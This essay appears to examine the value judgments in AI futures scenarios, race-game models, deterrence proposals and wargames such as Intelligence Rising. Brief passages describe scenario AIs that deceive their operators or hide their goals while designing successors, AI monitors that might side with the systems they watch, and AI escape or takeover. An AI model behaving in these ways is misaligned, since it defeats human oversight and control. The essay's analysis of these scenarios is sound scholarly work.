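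The poor are rich compared with people in 2026, as the epilogue says, and deprived compared with their neighbours, as the post says. The post adds that extra resources keep adding years of life at nearly the same rate, whereas a second mansion adds little to the first. This makes poverty more serious, but it also means that moving a galaxy from a poor person to a rich one leaves the total number of years unchanged. Someone who cared only about that total would have no reason to object. Objecting requires the further premise that it matters how the years are shared out, which many people would accept.

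The author suggests banning the sale of these shares, just as people can't sell themselves into slavery, and cites post-Soviet Russia as a warning. Ordinary citizens there received vouchers for shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. A ban would also stop trades that both sides wanted, so it gives equality some priority over choice. Another suggestion is to allocate only the nearest thousand light-years now and leave the rest to later generations. Plan A's supplement suggests a similar approach, with 10% of resources allocated now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium.

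*On owning galaxies* rejects the whole discussion, arguing that expecting today's property rights to survive such a change shows a lack of imagination. If they do survive, somebody will have to enforce them. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses a suggestion in Plan A's supplement to impose a requirement on every probe sent to colonise space, and considers using superintelligent surveillance to keep order there. People would then have to decide how much surveillance to accept in return for secure property.

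### Privacy, compared with what?

The same question arises much sooner on Earth, because Plan A's network taps would let governments read nearly all AI traffic. Plan A expects the whole economy to depend on AI by then. 1a3orn points out that a government could therefore see how people run their businesses, design their products and plan their election campaigns. 1a3orn compares this to giving the government physical access to every file on your computer, and asks whether oversight this universal has ever been justified.

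1a3orn thinks governments could easily drop Plan A's promise to offer some services without records and keep everything else. The US and China would both have strong reasons to respect the limits on chips, because each could destroy the other's chips, but nothing similar would make either respect its own citizens' privacy. The plan also bans more advanced open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines.

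Daniel Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C or D, which are other ways the US might respond to superintelligence. He argued that Plan A's wider spread of AI companies and its public research would make it harder for companies and governments to abuse their power. Only Plan S, the shutdown, could plausibly be less frightening in this respect.

The reply is strong as a comparison of the available plans but much weaker as an argument that Plan A protects privacy well enough, because the least bad plan can still be unacceptable. Kokotajlo's reasons also concern how likely governments are to misuse what they can see, whereas 1a3orn is worried about how much they can see. Having more AI companies doesn't reduce what governments can see if they can read every company's traffic.

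Another commenter argued that Plan A takes away little that people would otherwise have kept, because few people run open-weight models privately today and governments will probably restrict the most advanced ones anyway. 1a3orn replied that private AI, like encryption, protects even those who don't use it. If enough people use encryption, a government can't treat its use as a sign of guilt, and anyone who comes under suspicion later can switch to it. 1a3orn agreed that open-weight models were fairly unlikely to remain available throughout, but saw no reason to stop fighting for them.

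By this point they largely agree about what is likely to happen. They disagree about whether to compare Plan A with the most likely future or with one that 1a3orn thinks is worth fighting for. They may also disagree about whether privacy is just one benefit among many. Someone who thinks a government has no right to read everybody's conversations won't change their mind because the economy doubles every year. Kokotajlo also concedes that Plan S, the shutdown, might be better for privacy, so the case for preferring Plan A has to rest on something else, such as its economic benefits or the chance that the agreement lasts.

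### Animals and AI systems

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to play out a future in which most of those affected are animals, who can't complain as people who lose their privacy can. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes the event. The organisation, which works for the welfare of all sentient beings, adapted the game from the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise for *AI 2027*. Players took the parts of governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, advocates, funders and the media, and played four rounds in three hours.

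The game began in January 2029. China was introducing "Golden Wing", an AI system for farming caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. The US government banned cultivated meat by executive order in the first round. Advocates campaigned against Golden Wing in Africa but had little effect on consumers, who wanted cheap and plentiful food. When the EU blocked Golden Wing chicken, China offered a cage-free version.

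After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had developed AGI. Vegan employees at one AI company had gone on strike over its work for animal agriculture. The strike worked briefly, but AGI made the strikers replaceable and the government ordered the company to fire them. Some animal charities lost their tax status, and a donor tried to assassinate the president. By the final round, the US and China were close to a world war. One participant said afterwards that the game had made them sad.

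All the players were leaders in the animal movement, yet some of them, playing the US government, banned cultivated meat. They were asked to stay in character and presumably did what they thought a government would do. An exercise may therefore not protect an interest, even if its players care about it, when their roles give them no reason to. The evidence is limited, and Sentient Futures warns that the game was only as good as the players' understanding of their characters. This run of the animal scenario and an earlier one both ended in a confrontation between the US and China, but both used a format built around AI competition. Next time, the organisers would make players spend more of their moves on animals.

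Advocates spoke for the animals, but they also had organisations to keep running. Much of the write-up is about funding, coalitions and tax status. These matter to animals only if they lead to better treatment, and no one tracked how the animals were doing. Alternative proteins gained ground almost everywhere outside the US, mainly because governments wanted secure food supplies. This may have spared more animals than all the campaigns did, or Golden Wing may have outweighed it. A player could feel that the movement had lost even though the animals had done fairly well.

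Any tally would involve its own value judgments. In the game, China considered moving from pork to chicken because chickens turn feed into meat more efficiently. That would help feed people in a war, but it takes many chickens to replace one pig. Participants wondered whether advocates should encourage people to keep eating pork. The answer depends on whether a chicken and a pig count equally and on how badly farms treat each, and a measure of food security includes neither.

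AI systems may also have interests, but scenarios rarely take them into account. GO-Science's "Take-Off" mentions, under adoption, that some people argue for AI rights because they believe machines are conscious. It treats this as a fact about public opinion and doesn't consider whether these people are right. In Plan A, billions of AI systems as clever as the greatest human geniuses work in guarded data centres. Alexander says that if any of them escape or come close, humans should be prepared to trade with them. Trading with AI systems because they have power is different from giving them moral standing, which would require counting their interests even when they were securely contained.

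The plan's supplement on space governance goes a little further. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, it says that torture and slavery are hard to define, raises the question of what counts as a negative experience, and suggests that superintelligence could help answer it. If the AI workers of the 2030s turn out to have had such experiences, that answer will come after they have done the work, though waiting for it may be sensible for rules about distant galaxies.

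### Ranking the five British futures

The GO-Science futures can show how much depends on the way people combine gains with losses. Each future has a score from 1 to 5 on six axes. Despite the "strong" and "weak" of the chart descriptions, the scores measure levels, not merit: a 5 means a lot of something by 2030, relative to what is plausible, whether or not it is welcome. These are the scores that GO-Science published:

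| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

To rank the futures, a reader first has to decide which direction is better on each axis. More security and more cooperation are easy to defend. People who value existing jobs will want less displacement, so they need to subtract each displacement score from 6. Whether more capability, distribution and adoption are better is debatable. Wide distribution makes AI cheap in "Open Frontier" but also helps criminals, and high capability in "Take-Off" brings both new medicines and systems with hidden goals. This example counts more of all three as better.

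Adding up the published scores puts "Augmented Growth" first with 22, followed by "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off" with 18 each, "Open Frontier" with 16 and "Slow Burn" with 13. Reversing the displacement scores gives "Augmented Growth" 24, "Slow Burn" 17, "Open Frontier" and "Transformation Economy" 16 each, and "Take-Off" 14. This decision moves "Slow Burn" from last place to second, and "Take-Off" from joint second to last.

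The reader then has to weight the six axes. Suppose three officials do this differently. The first weights them all equally. The second puts jobs first, giving displacement 70% of the weight and each of the other axes 6%. The third puts technology first, giving capability and adoption 40% each and the other four axes 5% each. For the official who puts jobs first, "Slow Burn" scores 0.70 × 5 + 0.06 × (1 + 3 + 4 + 1 + 3) = 4.22.

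| Scenario | Equal weights | Jobs first | Technology first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 2.83 (2nd) | 4.22 (1st) | 1.55 (5th) |
| Open Frontier | 2.67 (joint 3rd) | 2.88 (3rd) | 2.20 (4th) |
| Augmented Growth | 4.00 (1st) | 4.00 (2nd) | 3.65 (2nd) |
| Transformation Economy | 2.67 (joint 3rd) | 2.24 (4th) | 3.60 (3rd) |
| Take-Off | 2.33 (5th) | 1.48 (5th) | 3.85 (1st) |

The officials all use the same scores, but each has a different favourite. Still, only quite extreme weights move "Augmented Growth" out of first place. If the other axes share the remaining weight equally, "Slow Burn" leads only when jobs get more than about 62% of the weight. "Take-Off" needs more than 75% on capability and adoption together. Officials with moderate views could therefore agree on "Augmented Growth" without settling their exact priorities.

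This arithmetic is only an illustration, and GO-Science doesn't add up its scores. Adding them assumes that a step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as a step from 4 to 5, and leaves out anything that has no axis. For example, the official who puts technology first may really want economic growth. That official gives "Transformation Economy" and "Augmented Growth" almost the same score, but in the narrative for "Transformation Economy", unemployment and falling wages cancel out nearly all the growth that AI should have brought.

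A weighted sum also lets a high score on one axis make up for a very low score on another. "Take-Off" ranks first under the technology weighting even though it scores 1 for security and its AI systems are deceiving the people who run them. An official could instead rule out any future with a security score of 1 and rank the rest. "Augmented Growth" would then come first under the technology weighting too, narrowly ahead of "Transformation Economy". The weights would be the same, so the new ranking would come entirely from the rule for combining the scores.

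People who use the scenarios can change the ranking again by changing the list. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set, it assumed advanced AI and kept only "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off". This suited its aim of seeing how the health and care system would cope with advanced AI, but it removed the future that ranks first when jobs are the priority. The department also considered patient experience and equity, for which the original has no axes, and redefined security as whether governance can manage risk "without constraining competitiveness". Rules that protected patients but slowed companies down could score well on GO-Science's axis but badly on the department's.

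### Can everything except extinction wait?

There is a good case for governments to prevent human extinction first and leave the arguments about jobs, privacy and galaxies for later. Nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, and unlike a bad tax, it can't be reversed. So it makes sense to rule out futures that carry a high risk of it, whatever they offer in return.

The goal of avoiding extinction is little help in judging outcomes. Among the five British scenarios, only "Take-Off" describes a threat to humanity's existence, so someone who cared only about extinction would have no way to rank the other four. The AI Futures Project also uses a broader criterion. It rejects strategies with a high chance of "human extinction or global dictatorship", and rejecting dictatorship depends on a view about who should hold power.

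People who agree that extinction would be terrible, and agree on how likely it is, can also disagree about how much to give up to avoid it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying superintelligence by ten years would cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 3%. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 160 million lives on average. But about 60 million people die each year, and if superintelligence could have prevented half of those deaths, the delay would mean 300 million more deaths. Someone who counts only people alive today should oppose the delay. Someone who also counts 100 billion people who might live later should support it, because cutting the risk by two percentage points would save another 2 billion lives on average.

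Alexander thinks Plan A largely avoids such trade-offs because powerful AI would create enough wealth to satisfy everyone. Under the plan, people who hoped for a cure for cancer by 2050 get one by 2035, even though AI progress has slowed down. This is a good answer to people who fear that caution means poverty. It is a weaker answer to people who care about privacy or their country's lead over others, because growth can't restore lost privacy or put two countries ahead of each other.

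Some of these decisions also can't be postponed, because a deal to prevent extinction has to specify who can inspect the data centres and who gets the proceeds, and those terms may be hard to change later. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests ways to keep options open, such as delaying decisions about space and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. It also says that some of its ideas might conflict with reducing existential risk. A temporary institution is easier to replace if it turns out to be unjust, but it may expire while the danger remains.

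Postponing a decision requires someone to enforce the delay. Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, once safe, works out its values before doing anything irreversible. Others have proposed a related idea, "viatopia", a society that could still reach many good futures. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that both sound liberal in the abstract but risk becoming illiberal in practice, and that markets and democracy would still work well in the far future. For example, a government that wants to postpone dividing up the galaxies would have to stop any company from launching a probe, even if the company disagreed with the delay.

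## Which actors are treated as rational

A company that launched its probe despite a government-enforced delay would look irrational to the government and sensible to its own shareholders. Both could be right, because people use "rational" for at least four qualities. Consistency means choosing whatever best serves your own goals, given what you expect others to do. Competence means having accurate beliefs and being able to carry out a plan. Reasonableness means giving fair weight to other people's interests and arguments. Predictability means only that others can tell what you will do next.

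If the company wants a galaxy and correctly expects nobody to stop it, launching the probe is consistent with its goals and competent, but hardly reasonable towards everyone who agreed to wait. If it announced the launch years ago, it is also predictable, but someone can be predictable without being rational, like a man who starts a fight whenever he gets drunk.

Formal models of an AI race mostly treat a state as rational if it acts consistently with its preferences. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that each state picks the strategy that best serves its preferences, given what it expects its rival to do. That strategy depends on what the state prefers, and they assume that it cares mainly about its survival, prosperity or position among other states. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume that states put survival and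 security first. They say that they don't argue for this assumption because they want to show that the case for racing fails on its own terms.

An author makes value judgments when assigning these goals. "Survival" could mean the survival of a country's people, its constitution or its ruling party. A government that gives up its lead in AI to spare its people a 10% risk of death is acting rationally if it puts the people first, but perhaps not if it puts national rank first. What a particular government wants is a factual question, but the claim that racing is "in America's interest" also suggests what American leaders ought to want, and readers can easily accept that suggestion without noticing it.

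### How much is winning worth?

A simple game shows how much a country's best choice depends on its goals. Two countries each choose whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. The numbers show how good each result is for the country making the choice.

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let q be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is worth 4q on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q. Holding back is better when 4q > 2 + q, or q > 2/3, so a country should race unless it trusts its rival enough to hold back. Both countries holding back and both racing are each stable outcomes, because neither country gains by being the only one to change course.

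If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and nothing else changes, racing is worth 5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 3q. This is more than the 4q from holding back, even if the other country is certain to hold back. Racing is now always the better choice for each country, although both would still be better off if neither raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, while Katzke and Futerman call the first kind of game, where racing alone is worth 3, a trust dilemma.

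Anyone who uses this kind of game to argue that "the race is inevitable" has assumed either that the countries can't trust each other enough or that racing alone is worth at least as much as mutual restraint. Whether they can trust each other enough is a factual question. The value of winning is partly factual too, because it depends on whether superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest. But people who agree that it would can still disagree about how good that domination would be.

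Katzke and Futerman argue that the real race is a trust dilemma. People who want the US to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival has reason to attack the project before it is finished, and losing control of such a powerful system would threaten the country that built it. Success would also give whoever controls the system so much power at home that American democracy might not survive. These dangers make racing alone less attractive.

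The argument about democracy applies only to a government that values democracy. A ruler who wanted unchecked power would see the same result as a gain, and might rationally race. Katzke and Futerman can leave that ruler out because they are answering people who want America to race in order to protect liberal democracy.

The model by Roussel and colleagues explicitly includes the harm from a catastrophe, setting the value of a safe win at 1 and the harm from losing control at C. A country that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. In a much simpler version of their model, a country is sure to reach superintelligence first if it races and gets nothing if it doesn't. The expected value of racing is then 0.85 − 0.15C, which is positive when C is below about 5.7. By this calculation, an official should race if they think losing control would be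 five times as bad as a safe win would be good, but not if they think it would be ten times as bad.

Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set a far stricter limit. He would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). By the same arithmetic, that limit makes sense for someone who considers the catastrophe more than 300,000 times as bad as success would be good. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to stay close to Compton's limit. They fear that officials will accept a risk above 10%, just as people who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War considered defeat worse than the risk of nuclear war. Such an official would be acting consistently, so anyone who objects has to object to the official's goals.

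In the full model, the countries may both pause, both race or need to trust each other. The leader may also pause while the country behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues think a mutual pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Part of their evidence is a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. But the model depends on how much governments fear this, and a public poll is evidence of that only if governments share the public's fears or have to respond to them.

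Researchers who run race games with real people also have to choose the payoffs and risks. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development earns more points in every round, whatever the other player does. If both players are always safe, each can expect 59 points over the whole race. If both are always unsafe, each can expect 68 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding a disaster that wipes out their winnings. These expected scores are equal when the risk of disaster is 9/68, or about 13%. Below that level, racing is best for both players, but above it the same moves give both a lower expected score than if they had both stayed safe.

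### A wise America and everyone else

In Plan A, the US and China both hold back. The US does so because the scenario assumes it is competent and reasonable; *Introducing Plan A* says it "makes only good choices". China only has to pursue its own goals to do the same.

This assumption is reasonable because Plan A mainly advises American leaders, and it would be pointless to recommend a plan while assuming that they will ignore it. A chess coach who recommends a move also assumes that you will play it and that your opponent will reply with the best move available.

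Plan A assumes that America is wise and that China behaves as it naturally would. Since the plan needs an agreement between the two countries, it could just as well have been a Chinese plan with these roles reversed. That version would have needed to explain why Congress would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres and let Chinese companies catch up. Plan A avoids this half of the bargaining problem by assuming that America is wise. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the concessions most likely to attract China are also the ones most likely to be unacceptable in Washington.

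Friedman also objects that Plan A treats America as one person. In the story, an alarmed president reorganises the AI industry and commits the country to a long international agreement. In reality, private companies own the data centres, Congress controls spending, courts hear property claims, and the Senate has to approve treaties. Friedman thinks the plan gives America China's power to command industry and gives China America's openness to audit.

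A country can also lack consistent preferences even if everyone in it has them. Suppose three equally strong groups in Washington rank a race, a deal with China and a complete shutdown. The first prefers the race, then the deal, then the shutdown. The second prefers the deal, then the shutdown, then the race. The third prefers the shutdown, then the race, then the deal. Two of the three groups prefer the race to the deal, two prefer the deal to the shutdown, and two prefer the shutdown to the race. America's choice then depends on which options come to a vote first. An author who writes that America rationally chooses the deal has also decided which group gets its way.

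### Does China have to wake up?

In Plan A, China signs the deal because it is behind, but 1a3orn doubts that China sees itself as losing. The US may be about eight months ahead in AI models, but China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. 1a3orn isn't sure that the American lead will grow, that an eight-month lead would decide anything, or that Chinese leaders would believe it even if it were true. For China to sign, its leaders would have to come to believe within a few years that only one of the most invasive deals in history could save them.

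An AI Futures Project author conceded that if China caught up, or didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, the argument that China would want a deal would be much weaker. The author added that the US would then have more reason to want one, because the country that is falling behind generally does. That seems right, but it leaves the same problem with the roles reversed. If China were ahead, Plan A would need China to be wise, and the story portrays only America that way.

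Friedman objects instead that Plan A treats disagreement with its authors as a lack of information. Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers of superintelligence and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under international inspection. The Communist Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to its own security, and inspections would expose sensitive research and limit what the army could build.

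In the race game, suppose Chinese leaders dislike inspections so much that mutual restraint is worth only 2.5 to them instead of 4, and the other numbers keep their original values. Racing alone is worth 3 and racing together is worth 2, so racing is better for China whatever America does. More evidence about the dangers of AI might still change their minds by lowering the value of racing, but building trust alone would not.

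*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* addresses some of this. It says the present situation is terrible for China and predicts that its leaders will "wake up to this reality" as AI improves and the US stays ahead. Alexander adds that China has many of the same worries as America, including social disruption and the risk to human existence. These are plausible reasons for China to want some agreement, but they don't show that it would accept this one. "Wake up" also implies that China's leaders don't yet see the facts, when they may know them and have other priorities.

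Plan A's authors are not very confident in it either. Friedman reports that they individually give it a 3–15% chance of happening, and estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. They are therefore more honest about the plan than some of its critics suggest, though readers can't tell from a low probability which assumption about China the authors consider weakest.

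### What deterrence needs

Some proposals rely on threats, so that rivals hold back without trusting each other. Hendrycks and colleagues describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any country's attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. They might begin by spying and secretly corrupting the AI's training. If that failed, they could escalate to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally a wider conflict. Because each country expects this, none makes the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in this situation, and they say they are describing it, not calling for attacks.

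*Superintelligence Strategy* says that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), like nuclear deterrence, requires dangerous AI to be "restricted to rational actors". It proposes keeping AI chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, so that decisions stay with "more responsible states". Here "rational" means something like "responsible". A small pariah state may pursue its goals consistently. North Korea's government, for example, has kept itself in power for decades. There may be excellent reasons to deny such a state advanced chips, but they concern what it wants and whom it might hurt, not whether it is rational.

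Deterrence also depends on how much the major powers want to win. If a project costs a country 10 units and success is worth 100, the country should abandon it only if the chance of sabotage is above 90%. If success is worth 1,000, it should carry on until that chance reaches 99%. A government that believes its survival depends on winning may therefore be rational and still very hard to deter. For MAIM to stay peaceful, that government must also prefer losing its data centre to starting a war over it.

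Katzke and Futerman hold nearly the same view of states as Hendrycks and colleagues but are much less hopeful. They agree that a rational rival would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. The rival might then launch a limited attack, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, and gamble that America wouldn't respond with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this possibility mainly as a reason nobody would start the project. Assuming that states are rational doesn't settle who is right, because that also depends on whether each side reads the other's threats correctly.

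Technical changes could make the threats more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threatening missile attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest precautions such as building data centres far from cities, agreeing in advance on the steps of escalation, and promising not to fortify the data centres.

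Plan A lets the US and China destroy each other's chips, and this threat requires similar restraint. Friedman doubts that vulnerable data centres make countries more peaceful, since a government that fears losing them in a false alarm has a reason to strike first. 1a3orn adds that Beijing might worry about an unstable American president destroying the chips for some unrelated reason. Under the deal, China's economy would depend on America acting wisely long after the story's first presidential term ends.

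### A public that panics

Ordinary people rarely appear as rational actors in these scenarios. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise worried about public panic, and companies now make similar plans. In October, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what might happen after an AI catastrophe. They considered a cyberattack most likely, perhaps one that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water.

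The planners expected Democrats in Congress to try to shut AI down quickly, and they concentrated on educating members of Congress before that happened. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's exercises cover a range of scenarios, which it doesn't treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

Five days later, Sean Lawson, who has studied the American debate about cyberattacks, criticised these plans in *The Day After 2* (Lawson 2026). He argues that the companies are following an old script from that debate, which treats catastrophe as inevitable, "assumes the public will panic", and has Washington act only afterwards or out of fear. The phrase "the day after" comes from a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. RAND later used the phrase for its own exercises, including a 1996 study in which Iran launches devastating cyberattacks. Lawson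 notes that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses in the present war.

Lawson accepts that companies should plan for emergencies, but thinks such scenarios also work as marketing aimed at Congress. That fits Curi's report that executives want to influence the laws politicians turn to after a disaster. This doesn't show that the companies exaggerate the danger, since a company that expected a catastrophe would also want to talk to Congress.

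The evidence about panic is stronger. Lawson's earlier paper for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University draws on work by historians and sociologists of disaster, who have consistently found that modern societies withstand disasters better than military and emergency planners often assume. This research is mostly about other kinds of disaster, so an attack by AI systems could turn out differently, but it puts the burden of proof on an author who writes that the public panics.

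Curi's article, however, refers to revolt and never mentions panic. Revolt can be reasonable, since people who lose their water supply because of a product they never wanted have good grounds to demand restrictions on it. A planner who treats their anger as a communication problem has already decided that the restrictions would be a mistake.

Behaviour that looks like panic may be consistent with what people expect to happen. Someone who expects everyone else to empty their bank accounts tomorrow has good reason to empty their own today, even if the bank would survive if everyone waited. Two countries that race because neither trusts the other are in the same position. Yet an author is likely to describe the countries as facing a strategic dilemma and the bank's customers as panicking. It would be fairer to describe what people do in both cases, for example that a third of customers withdraw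 their savings on the first day, and let readers judge whether they are being foolish.

### AI as a single agent

Many scenarios instead present AI as more consistent than any government. Krier calls this the "Sand God" view, presumably because chips are made from sand. In passages quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, he says it rests on questionable assumptions, such as that AI has "drives", is inherently misaligned and will inevitably try to take over. He accepts that AI may become extremely capable, but doubts that these capabilities have to arrive "packaged as a unitary entity with drives of its own".

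The authors reply that they know no better way to talk about what AI systems do than by attributing motives to them. People inside the leading companies do the same because it helps them predict an AI's behaviour. Philosophers call this the intentional stance. The authors add that their scenario contains many AIs with different goals, not a single AI with one set, and that they expect a smooth acceleration over months or years rather than a sudden leap to superintelligence.

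The intentional stance is useful where people can check its predictions. Assuming that a chess program wants to protect its queen helps an opponent predict its moves, but this doesn't show that the program wants to go on existing after the game. Scenario authors have to extend the same language to situations nobody has observed, such as an AI that hides its goals for years while it designs its successor. They may be right, but its usefulness to engineers today is only modest evidence that they are.

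Having many AIs doesn't fully answer Krier either, because each could still be an agent with drives, but the number matters to the plot. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 acts like one character with one purpose, although OpenBrain runs many copies of it. In Plan A, AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything the most capable systems do and report anything suspicious to humans. This works only if the watchers don't side with the systems they watch. Readers should check whether an author treats AI systems as one agent when they threaten people and as many when they protect people, and whether the author explains the difference.

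How an author describes AI also affects whether it seems to have standing. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI systems beside states and terrorists as threats to national security, and warn that a race could hand "the final victory" to the AIs. They also want to postpone the question of AI rights, because nobody can tell whether a machine is conscious and rights might be impossible to take back. These positions are compatible, since something can be dangerous without having interests that count. But words such as "victory" and "drives" suggest that AI has interests, and a reader may fairly ask why this language appears in the chapter on threats but not in the chapter on rights.

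### RAND's two Cold War Games

In the 1950s, some of RAND's mathematicians described people as machines. They wanted to use games to predict the results of American strategy, and one of them, Olaf Helmer, said that a human player acts like "an analogue computer", which receives information and produces decisions. RAND's social scientists thought this was absurd and designed a rival game. Both groups called their game the Cold War Game. Emery (2021) compares the two games in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, using RAND's archives.

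In the mathematicians' game, players jointly managed 19 countries with simple economies, and could trade, form alliances, stir up strikes or go to war. They played for two weeks under fixed rules and could see one another's boards. The social scientists' game had far fewer rules. Specialists, joined by three senior diplomats in the last of four rounds, acted for the governments of the US, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. Players made their moves in secret, and referees rejected unrealistic moves. A separate group introduced events that no government controlled, such as famines and the deaths of important people.

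The social scientists also gave America a privilege much like the one it has in Plan A. The other teams had to do what they thought their governments would really do, while the American team could ignore domestic politics and follow whatever strategy it thought best. This let the designers test many American strategies, but it also meant that the game could show what an American government free of domestic politics might achieve, which is more than any real one could.

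Players in the mathematicians' game used nuclear weapons several times. Once, the US and the Soviet Union dropped hydrogen bombs on each other in the opening moves, and a third player, representing an invented Middle East, then occupied them both. Players in the social scientists' game never used nuclear weapons. One participant, W. P. Davison, wrote that they felt a "crushing responsibility", and that people who had called for bold policies in their publications became as cautious as everyone else.

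Other players also did not fit the simple model of a rational state. The French team changed its commitments so often that it exasperated the Americans, much as the real French government did. The Soviet team adopted a peaceful foreign policy while it modernised its army, and this divided the Western allies more than a threat might have. Neither problem would have appeared in a model that treated the Western alliance as a single player.

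Emery thinks the realistic game brought out the players' emotions, and through them their moral judgment. This may be true, but the comparison can't prove it, because the games had different players, rules and purposes, and each was played only a few times. Emery admits that it isn't certain why the mathematicians' players were so quick to use the bomb. They may have been testing the game's limits or not taking it seriously. Players in the realistic game may have held back partly out of self-interest, although Emery replies that self-interest should have produced restraint in both games.

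Neither game's surviving records contain an explicit moral argument. Players in the social scientists' game had an opportunity to make one, because the rules allowed them to submit written reasons for their moves and let the referee demand them. Later games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed the same model. Reid Pauly, whose research Emery describes, studied 26 of them from 1958 to 1972 and found that players used nuclear weapons in only two. The players talked about deterrence, whether the weapons would work, and what allies and the public would think, but they rarely said that using nuclear weapons would be wrong.

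According to Emery, players kept moral arguments private because strategists at the time regarded them as emotional and inexpert. If so, the notes from an exercise can make its players look more like the formal model than they were. A player who is horrified by an option may tell the group that it would "damage our credibility", because colleagues will accept that argument. The designers noticed more than the records show. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959), Goldhamer and Speier valued the games for education, for testing strategies and for suggesting new research, and they also wrote, in a passage Emery quotes, that players came to understand the "moral and intellectual difficulties" of foreign policy.

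The social scientists also complained that the mathematicians hadn't removed human judgment from their game but had only hidden it in the variables. Under the rules, a country's first hydrogen bomb attack would normally destroy half of the target's capital and 30% of its population, and a quarter of the remaining workforce would spend the next year on emergency service. The game then continued, so someone had decided that a country would still be there to take its next turn after such an attack, and players couldn't challenge that decision through their moves.

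## What the rules, the umpire and language-model players allow

Every exercise contains decisions like the mathematicians' rule about hydrogen bombs, and they limit what its players can discover.

The list of available moves is the most obvious limit. If a government can regulate, subsidise or attack an AI company but can't call a referendum, the game can't show whether a referendum would have helped. Turn length determines how fast anyone can react, so a government that moves once a year will look slow beside a company that moves every month. A team that can't see its rivals' research has to guess, and may prepare for the worst. Victory conditions set the players' goals. The umpire rules on whether each move succeeds, and players soon learn which kinds the umpire tends to think will work.

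Designers can't avoid these decisions, and many are sensible shortcuts for fitting ten years of history into an afternoon. They become hidden assumptions when someone reports a result as a discovery even though the rules made it likely.

### Inside Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. It is documented well enough to trace some results to its rules. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on almost 200 hours of play, from 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

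Four teams, usually of two or three people, play the US, China and two companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which covers two years, a team can take any two policy actions its players think of, and it divides its research capacity among AI projects. Teams commit to their decisions before they know what the others are doing, and they can keep either kind of decision secret. The facilitator then resolves all the decisions at once.

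Research follows a fixed "technology tree" with two branches, one for language and models of the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and last level, teams can build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. New applications bring predefined "concerns", which are harmful side effects that teams can use actions to reduce.

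For policy actions, the facilitator relies on judgment, dice and a set of scores. Each team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power, and another score tracks global stability. If the US team tries to nationalise a company, for example, it may have to pass an extra test that represents opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, a die roll helps determine whether it is safe. Each team has its own victory conditions, and under some conditions everybody loses.

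### Which outcomes did the rules make likely?

Each facilitator separately wrote down recurring storylines. A fourth author, who hadn't run any of the games, then led them in sorting their notes into twelve groups. Teams spied on one another constantly. Companies raced, and talked to governments about safety while often neglecting it themselves. The side that was behind often attacked the side that was ahead to stop it from deploying its system. China's company usually acted as an arm of its government, while American companies bargained with theirs, for instance over autonomous weapons. Conflict over Taiwan and its chips slowed AI down but didn't stop it.

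Several of the patterns have an identifiable source in the design.

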